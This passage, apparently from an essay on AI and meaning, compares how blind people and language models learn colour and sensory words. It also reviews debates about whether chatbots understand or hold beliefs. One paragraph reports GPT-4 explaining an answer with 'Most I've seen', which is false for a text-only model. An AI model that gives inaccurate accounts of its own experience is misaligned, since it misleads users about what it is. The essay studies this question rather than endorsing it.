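Blind people did worst on color, although it is the easiest of the three to put into words. They should have done best on it if they had learned about appearance by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while most sighted people said skin. Sharks do have scales,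 but the scales are too fine to see easily.

Inference helps less with color because color is a poor guide to an animal's kind. Swans, sheep and polar bears are all white. Locke could instead argue that blind people have felt round things and can attach the word "round" to that memory, but have no memory of white to attach to "polar bear". Kim and colleagues admit they cannot fully rule out this explanation.

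*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study by Kim and others, which tested whether blind people know anything about color beyond such pairings of words. Only half of the 20 blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the 19 sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same color, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgments about unfamiliar objects on an imaginary island, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power, even though they couldn't have memorized the answers.

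People can also give sensible explanations when they are unsure of the facts. In *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, Rosen gives the example of polar bears: someone unsure of their color might reason that they are black to absorb heat or white to blend in. Someone who reasons like this has not confused color with texture. Locke was therefore wrong about what blind people can learn, even if they lack something that sighted people have.

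### Two forms of color knowledge in the brain

In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Wang, Men and colleagues used brain imaging to compare the regions that support knowledge of objects' colors in blind and sighted people. Some regions supported it only in sighted people, while one, in the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe, supported it in both groups. They propose that sighted people have two kinds of color knowledge, one derived from the senses and one from language and thought, while people blind from birth have only the second. Yanchao Bi, one of the researchers, developed this into a general theory in *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* (2021).

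Sighted people also rely partly on color knowledge derived from language. Neuroscience News' *Color Knowledge Tied to Language-Visual Brain Circuitry* notes that dementia patients with damage to the anterior temporal lobe struggle to say what color things are, although their visual areas are relatively normal. It also reports a study of 33 stroke patients that linked color knowledge to the connections between language and visual areas. Some knowledge of object colors doesn't require language, however. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found it in monkeys, which have no developed language system.

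The second form of knowledge seems to be a human counterpart of what language models learn, but a brain region that works without sight may still depend on other senses. Ostarek and Bottini, in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, raise the possibility that blind people map colors onto other senses. Some evidence suggests that they could. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) report in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that blind people judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Blind people may have learned this association from language, but they know from experience what heaviness feels like.

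### Models that answer the same questions

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colors helps one object serve its purpose, as it does for the fairy tale book, but doesn't help the other.

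Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colors to the objects that benefit from them. An individual sighted person's answers correlated with the average of a separate sighted group at 0.72, and a blind person's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated with individuals in either group at 0.50. For the difference within each pair, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23), while blind and sighted people agreed at 0.51. Hauptman and colleagues take this as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colorfulness in partly different ways. But with only 30 pairs, chance could account for much of the gap between these figures.

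The errors are more informative, because blind people and language models make different ones. Half of blind people do not call bananas yellow, but GPT-4 correctly calls axolotls pink and aardvarks brown. Smaller models may call bananas green, because people tend to mention a color when it is unusual, but blind people do not seem to make that mistake. People have limited memory, so it helps them to work out why things have the colors they do, whereas a model can store a great many separate facts. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 also has something like a theory of why things are colorful.

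Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to judge the similarity between pairs of colors, pitches, tastes, consonants, timbres and loudness levels. The models' judgments correlated with people's in all six cases. The color judgments reproduced the color wheel, on which violet lies next to red although the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum. The pitch judgments reproduced a spiral that places notes an octave apart close together. Both patterns reflect how people perceive light and sound, so text must contain at least this much information about perception. However, the color test gave the models codes that specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should mix, so the question already contained some of the information about similarity.

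#### Ratings of thousands of words

The broadest comparison is less favorable to the models. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from thousands of people. Seven of the scales cover qualities that do not directly concern the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part.

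Xu and colleagues compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no good evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

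The overall decline from left to right supports the paper's title, but GPT-4's results fit the title poorly. On the scales for touch and for actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4's ratings matched individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings matched one another. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because one person's ratings are erratic, and anything close to the average rating will predict them better than another person's ratings do. The result still shows that a system can give typical answers about touch without touching anything.

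Xu and colleagues also looked at whether training on images helped. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini compared with PaLM, the figure was 26%. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in other ways too. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' ratings are generally closer to people's, so size may explain part of the gain. Gemini also fell short of the human benchmark on the scale for vision, despite its training on images.

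Researchers disagree on whether GPT-4 counts as blind. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 learned from images. If the version Hauptman and colleagues used also learned from images, its answers about colorful objects are not clean evidence of what language alone can teach. Testing newer models will not settle the matter either, since most current products accept images.

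Later work makes the models' ratings harder to interpret. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues trained models further on some of the human ratings. This substantially improved the models' ratings, according to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026). The training gave the models more human ratings but no new sense. A high score therefore does not show that a model has any sensory contact with things, and a low score may mean that people seldom write about how they move their torsos.

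### The study of color metaphors

Ethan Nadler, Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and others compared how people with normal color vision, colorblind people, painters and ChatGPT matched colors to abstract words and to invented ones such as "gricker". GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly chose green for "gricker". According to Stanford's business school, the samples included more than 500 men with normal color vision and more than 150 colorblind men, and the researchers put the questions to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times.

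Colorblind people and people with normal color vision gave very similar answers. GPT-3.5 was consistent, but its color associations often differed from theirs. USC Chan, a school of occupational therapy at the University of Southern California, reports that the model also had more trouble than people did with unfamiliar metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy", and with naming the opposite of green. Its explanations mentioned bodily experience less often than people's did. Painters were the most likely to use such experience to interpret new metaphors.

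Nadler argues in an article from Stanford (2025) that models would "nail color metaphors" if statistics were all that mattered, and that people do better because their reasoning is grounded in perception. The results do not fully support this, because GPT-3.5 is one early model and its failure does not show that text lacks the information. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* that GPT-4's ratings of how well 71 colors go with various concepts correlate strongly with people's. But they treat GPT-4 as a model that has learned from images, so their result does not show that text is enough.

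The agreement between colorblind people and others is also ambiguous. The article presents it as a sign that even limited experience of color is key, but it could also come from the language both groups share. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (2021) compared 64 colorblind men with 66 others and found that the two groups connect colors with emotions in much the same way, which it attributes mainly to language and conceptual knowledge. People blind from birth would make a better test, because they know the language but have never seen color. Many of them associate colors with adjectives much as sighted people do, for instance red with "hot", according to *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025). That counts against explaining the metaphor results by color vision alone.

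### How far the comparison reaches

Blind people's use of visual words is strong evidence against the view that understanding each word requires experiencing what it describes. Someone who has never seen light can distinguish a flash from a glow, reason about the colors of unfamiliar objects and be corrected about the color of bananas. It would be unreasonable to say that this person does not understand "glow". A critic therefore cannot dismiss a model's use of a color word just because the model has never seen the color.

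This does not show that a speaker needs no experience at all. The verbs of light that blind people know well differ in duration, intensity and rhythm, as do sounds and touches. Speed, Poort and colleagues found in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* that blind people rate the visual associations of words much as sighted people do but rely more on touch. The body may play a part even in understanding "see", since *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) reports that blind people's posture affects their memory for phrases containing the word. These findings are all compatible with Harnad's theory that only some words need a direct connection to perception.

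Blind people also live among those who see. They choose clothes, ask what color something is and find out when they were wrong. The psychologist Jessica Love mentions "chance conversations about sunsets and outfits" as one source of their knowledge. A text-only model lacks sight, the other senses, a body and this kind of shared life, so if it falls short of a blind speaker, the comparison does not show which of these it needed. It also learns from far more text than any blind speaker could read. Xu and colleagues put the text behind GPT-3 at the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading. That much text might make up for missing experience on a test without replacing whatever the experience does for a person.

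Mandelkern and Linzen imagined a person, Izzy, who learns language in a sensory deprivation chamber. A case like Izzy's would separate these factors, but no such person exists, and among real children perception seems to affect even the first words. According to the International Congress of Infant Studies, some blind toddlers say "green" by 18 months, but in general blind and deaf toddlers are more likely to say words for things they can perceive.

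Almost all of these studies use words to test knowledge of other words, so they also cannot easily separate knowing how people use "yellow" from knowing what it stands for. Putnam's permutation argument applies here too, because the similarities among colors would stay roughly the same if every color word stood for the color a third of the way around the color wheel from its usual one. We have other grounds for saying that a blind speaker's "yellow" refers to yellow, such as the speaker's membership in a community that uses the word for that color. Whether we have comparable grounds for a model depends on the theory of reference, and better scores on color tests would not settle the question.

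In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Ellie Pavlick suggests that if researchers can find no measurable difference between the concepts of a grounded system and those of an ungrounded one, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question they are studying. That is reasonable for a theory of behavior, but researchers have to measure more than the answers, including how they are explained. When Hauptman and colleagues asked why an instruction manual would have few colors, a blind participant said that a single color would make it easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", as a sighted person would, but this is false if the model had learned only from text.

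## Behaviour, interpretation and what people attribute

A reader could take GPT-4's "Most I've seen" as a false claim about its past or as a turn of phrase from its training text. *Interpretationism*, which Lederman and Mahowald appealed to in the case of new names, offers a way to decide. On this view, a system has beliefs and means things by its words if attributing those beliefs and meanings to it is the best way to make sense of its behavior.

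### Two versions of interpretationism

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language. If one of them says "Es regnet" during a shower, the interpreter may guess that the sentence means "It is raining." The guess assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain and is being sincere. The interpreter has to know what people believe to find out what they mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was to assume that speakers are mostly rational and mostly right about what is in front of them, and to look for the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything they say and do.

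Davidson thought that interpreting speech includes making sense of what caused it. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. He held that this Swampman would mean nothing by "house", because it had never learned the word from anyone or anything. On his view, then, a model might be easy to interpret in conversation and still mean nothing by its words.

Daniel Dennett's version is less demanding. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and has noticed the undefended queen. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. He held that a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way really does have beliefs and desires.

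The intentional stance works well for chatbots much of the time. If Ana tells one that she is moving to The Hague and later asks whether she will need a raincoat there, we can predict a reply about Dutch weather without knowing any of the model's weights. But the predictions have to be accurate in many situations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) distinguishes internal representations from robust dispositions to act, and suggests that beliefs and desires require both. The main question is then whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation.

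*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, and argues that many AI systems have both by these definitions. It also considers the objection that we talk *as if* they do only because it is useful. Dennett would answer that predictive success is also what justifies attributing beliefs to people.

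Block's lookup-table machine is a problem for interpretationism. The machine only looks up stored replies, yet we could predict its conversation from the intentional stance as well as we predict a person's. An interpretationist can either accept that the machine has beliefs, which few people will find plausible, or add a requirement about how a system produces its behaviour. If they add the requirement, being interpretable as having beliefs is no longer enough for having them, and experiments on a language model's internal states become relevant.

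### From an answered question to a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They leave consciousness aside and do not begin with a theory of mind. They begin with everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then rely on connections among mental states, which they call holistic network assumptions. Applied to Claude's sentence about Madrid, the argument goes roughly like this:

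1. A user asked Claude for the capital of Spain, and Claude answered the question.
2. To answer a question, one has to understand it, and a good answer normally expresses knowledge.
3. Whoever knows that Madrid is the capital also believes it.
4. Answering is an action, and actions involve intentions and goals.
5. Therefore Claude has understanding, knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever defend the starting point by appealing to two supposed fallacies. The "just an X" fallacy, a close relative of the redescription fallacy, is the inference from "ChatGPT is autocomplete" to "ChatGPT is just autocomplete". A skeptic might add that text prediction fully explains what ChatGPT does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that a skeptic who leaves understanding out of what needs explaining has assumed the conclusion.

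Cappelen and Dever use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mental capacities. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they have minds. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who conclude that humans are mindless because we cannot remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

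The argument is weakest in the move from step 1 to step 2. A station departure board can answer the question of when the next train leaves, yet it understands nothing. In that thin sense of "answer", step 1 is obviously true but step 2 is false. In the richer sense that applies to a ticket clerk, step 2 is plausible, but asserting step 1 already assumes what the skeptic denies. Cappelen and Dever could reply that ChatGPT, unlike the board, handles questions nobody anticipated, asks what the user meant and changes its answer when corrected. That range of behavior, rather than the fact that people say it answered, is a good reason to treat ChatGPT differently from the board.

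Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend the more modest conclusion that the ordinary practice of attributing mental states to language models gives us a reason to think they have them, though further evidence can defeat it. They cite Harnad's remark that if we had written to a pen pal all our lives, we would not need to see the pen pal to infer a mind, and that it would be arbitrary to withdraw the inference on learning that the pen pal was a machine. They accept such attributions for states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire, but urge more caution about conscious experience. Understanding could belong to either group, depending on whether it requires consciousness.

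### Loose talk, fiction and role play

People who say that ChatGPT understood them may not mean it literally. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks" the colleague wrote a certain paper, because the alternative is to talk about which strings its weights make likely. But he thinks that "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that change what they do after finding something out. If we ask such a creature whether a pot is full of water, it can go and look, which a simple chatbot cannot do.

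Shanahan ranks systems by how much caution the word "belief" requires, which he presents as a claim about how to use the word and not about what models really are. A bare model only computes probabilities, so saying it has beliefs is misleading. A chatbot at least behaves in some way. Adding images, tools and finally a body makes the word more appropriate at each step, because the system becomes more like the people we ordinarily apply it to. Most current products are therefore well above the bottom of his scale.

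Cappelen and Dever deny that talk about ChatGPT is loose. A person who says that it is three o'clock will usually admit, if pressed, that it is two minutes to three. They argue that people who say ChatGPT understands do not retreat in this way, and have no more precise way of speaking to fall back on. But Shanahan's talk of weights and strings is more precise, however clumsy. Someone who says "It understood my question" might also well retreat if a colleague asked whether it *really* understood.

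On a fictionalist reading, people treat the chatbot as a character in a story. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's ersatz meaning and Sambrotta's simulated assertion are both fictionalist views. Cappelen and Dever object that people can choose what to pretend and can stop when they like, whereas users cannot simply stop taking ChatGPT to have answered them. This may show that users are not pretending, but an impression that people cannot help having can still be wrong, as when they see a face in an electrical socket.

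Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot plays a character, and that words like "believes" describe that character. Their example was the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start. If a user regenerates a chatbot's final reply, however, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Assuming that it was "thinking of" one object all along would then be a poor guide to its behavior, so an interpretationist should not attribute that thought to it.

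The role-play account explains why a chatbot can sound like a doctor in one conversation and a pirate in another. However, to play a doctor well, a system has to keep track of symptoms, drugs and what the patient has already said. If it does this with internal states that can be right or wrong, those states may have content even though the doctor is fictional. The account is therefore a better objection to the claim that a model has a stable personality than to the claim that it has any understanding.

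### Whether the answer depends on the framework

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton suspects that philosophers are arguing less about what models do than about which theory to apply. When a model outputs that Paris is the capital of France, people use the sentence to plan trips, infer that Lyon is not the capital, and correct the model if it is wrong. Followers of Grice also require nested intentions, causal theorists require links to the world, and teleosemanticists require a history of selection. Leighton argues that each group treats its own requirement as a condition for using language at all, so models fail by definition.

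Leighton calls the alternative "irenic pragmatism". It starts with what the rival theories all recognize, that language coordinates people, supports inferences and allows for correction. It adds a further requirement only when some purpose calls for it. For example, a passerby who reads "It's raining" on an absentmindedly scribbled note can still take an umbrella. Explaining this takes no theory of the writer's intentions, but finding out whether the writer lied does.

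On this basis, Leighton concludes that models are *norm-sensitive* but not *norm-responsible*. They adjust and repair their output in ways that keep a conversation going, but they do not treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them to. This was also the main difficulty in keeping score with a chatbot. Leighton also gives a minimal answer to whether models' sentences are about the world, which is that a sentence is about the world if people are entitled to treat it that way. Others must be able to challenge it, people must withdraw it when it proves wrong, and observations must be able to count against it. If someone says that a train arrives at three and no train has come by a quarter past, people are no longer justified in relying on the sentence.

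This explains why people can agree about everything a chatbot outputs and still disagree about whether it speaks. But the proposal is less neutral than its name suggests. Leighton and causal theorists disagree about what meaning is. A causal theorist thinks people are entitled to treat "Madrid" as being about Madrid *because* the word is connected with the city, while Leighton thinks the practice of challenge and correction is enough. Leighton also takes it as common ground that models have no beliefs or intentions, which Cappelen and Dever deny. Even if the verdict depends on the framework, much of the evidence does not. For instance, how reliably models correct themselves matters to every framework that mentions correction.

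### Concepts that models define but misapply

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, acknowledged that the word did not rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that no human would give this combination of answers. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, the fake façades supposedly built to impress an empress.

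They argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get both the definition and the examples wrong. Let f\* be the correct way of sorting examples into those that fit a concept and those that do not, and let f be the way a particular person or model sorts them. For people, a small set of questions, a *keystone*, can therefore be enough to show that f is f\*. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its f differs from f\* elsewhere. If models can do this, an exam that is valid for people is not valid for them.

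Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to apply the concept by judging examples, producing examples that met certain conditions, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit.

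| Task after a correct definition | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The rates differ from the percentages in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task. A model that guesses would get half of the examples wrong, so after doubling, a rate of 1 means guessing. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers and halves all three rates to correct for it. But the researchers had doubled only the first rate, so the post understates the other two and makes the models look better than they were.

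The post's other criticisms are stronger. Students often memorize a definition they can't use, so a definition is a doubtful keystone even for people. The study also has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people make them. They did try a stricter keystone, which required correct judgments of examples as well as a correct definition, and found that it helped only modestly. However, they then credited a model with understanding only if it got ten further questions right. A student who gets each question right 90% of the time would pass that test only about 35% of the time.

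In a further experiment, which needed no human graders, the researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 2%. Reasoning models have since become standard, and their lower rate suggests that much of the incoherence was not permanent.

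In another version, models wrote and answered new questions about a subject and then graded the answers. Their grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be mistaken. In one case, Claude was asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Many people who understand what a cousin is would make the same mistake.

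### Simple questions, many times over

By late 2026, the same models that were helping to prove famous theorems could still miscount coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) studied such failures with 544 prompts meant to be easy for people. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but test the same skill.

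The researchers ran 18 models six times on each prompt, without tools. They then estimated how often a model would get a prompt right on one try, and how often it would get all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen tries are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

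where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct tries. With six correct tries this is 1, and with five it is 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four prompts. A single failure in 24 tries therefore gives a family a score of 33%, although the model was right 96% of the time.

| Model | One try | Four tries at the same prompt | Four tries at each prompt in a family |
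|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, and all five solved at least one prompt in every family, so their failures rarely reflect a complete inability to do a kind of task. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the first two columns are almost the same, which means that it gets a given prompt right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes. Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same prompts. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

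An AI judge classified about 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second AI judge mostly confirmed its labels. The most common errors were misjudging a position or direction in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning hardly helped with these. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

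Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the prompts are not a fair sample of everyday questions. Nearly all of the 18 models came out later, so the selection targeted weaknesses that models tend to share rather than those specific to these models.

### Absent, partial or different understanding

A model that miscounts steaming mugs may still understand "mug", "steam" and "how many". A short-sighted person can make the same mistake while understanding the question. Most of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* are therefore poor evidence about understanding language, although they do count against the idea that image input gives a model anything like human sight. The 8% of wrong answers in which a model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one it was given are more relevant, because the model failed to respond to the question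 as written.

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, which also depends on attention, memory and the form of the task. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect memorization. But an isolated failure may have a cause other than a lack of competence. Models used to have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive tokens rather than letters, which is more like a perceptual limitation than a failure to understand counting.

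People fail in systematic ways too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller models often made the same mistake. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports something similar in newer ones. Researchers altered technical definitions and asked models whether they were correct, and every model accepted 69 of the falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both of the models that reasoned step by step accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. One of them wrote that a computer loads pages of memory "only when they are referenced", and then approved a definition that left this condition out. The model apparently missed the omission because it had learned the concept so well, as an expert proofreader may read past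 a missing word.

Models and people do not fail alike in general. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original prompt once, using only pen and paper. They were right 80.3% of the time on all 315 candidate prompts, and 90.8% of the time on the 136 used in the exam, which included only prompts that at least three of the four got right. People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while models showed the reverse. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

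Nobody tested whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row. If each answer independently had a 90.8% chance of being right, they would do so only about 21% of the time. This figure is not an estimate of human reliability, because real mistakes are not independent and people who could check their work would do better. But it shows that the strictest measure is a higher standard than we normally use when we say that someone understands simple questions.

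*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a failure proves the absence of a capacity only if the capacity is all or nothing, and argues that cognitive capacities come in degrees, even among people. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, but not with the kind that depends on a body and lasting learning. The evidence fits these descriptions better than a simple yes or no. Models that in 2025 could define a concept but often misapplied it had a partial grasp of it. The definitions with missing conditions and the reversed order of difficulty suggest a competence different from ours. Models also solved every family of problems at least once, which is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of understanding, unless understanding requires something that no test of behaviour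 could detect.

### What surveys measure

In the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people who worked on language technology whether some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". About half (51%) agreed, and 67% agreed when the question allowed training on images and other data as well. "Some non-trivial sense" is a low bar, and both questions were about possible future models, so even a person who agreed might have denied that any existing model understood anything.

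Philosophers were less divided about Searle's room. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 67% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward the view that the room does not understand, and 18% took the opposite view. We cannot infer from this what they would have said about a language model, because a philosopher could think that a room with a rulebook does not understand but that a trained network or a robot does.

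More recent surveys have mostly asked about experience. In 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 adults in the United States to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale from 1 to 100. About two thirds gave a rating above the lowest, and people who used ChatGPT more gave higher ratings. Counting every rating above the lowest groups people who are almost certain that ChatGPT has no experience with people who are convinced that it does. In 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience already existed. The median answer was 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public, rising to 25% and 30% for 2034. Neither survey asked whether models understand language, and someone who separates understanding from consciousness could answer that question differently.

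Answers like these are good evidence about the *concept* of understanding. If competent speakers say that a chatbot understood their question, and still say so after learning how it works, their concept probably does not require a body or a life at stake. If they take it back after learning that the chatbot has no experiences, the concept may require consciousness. Surveys that vary what people know about the system could test this directly, and would be more useful than another count of opinions.

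People's judgments about whether a language model understands are much weaker evidence about the model than about how people use the word "understand". English speakers once commonly called whales fish, which was evidence of how they used the word "fish" but not of whether whales have gills. Most people who talk to a chatbot see only its text, and companies train it on people's preferences, so its fluency and friendly manner can affect what people attribute to it whether or not it understands. Experts have more information, but their judgments also reflect the theories of meaning they already hold.

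Interpretationists have a reason to take attributions more seriously, because they think that having beliefs is just being best interpreted as having them. But the best interpretation is the one that predicts and explains the most, regardless of how many people choose it. When a user says that a chatbot understands ABAB rhyme, the test is whether it then writes lines that rhyme in that pattern.
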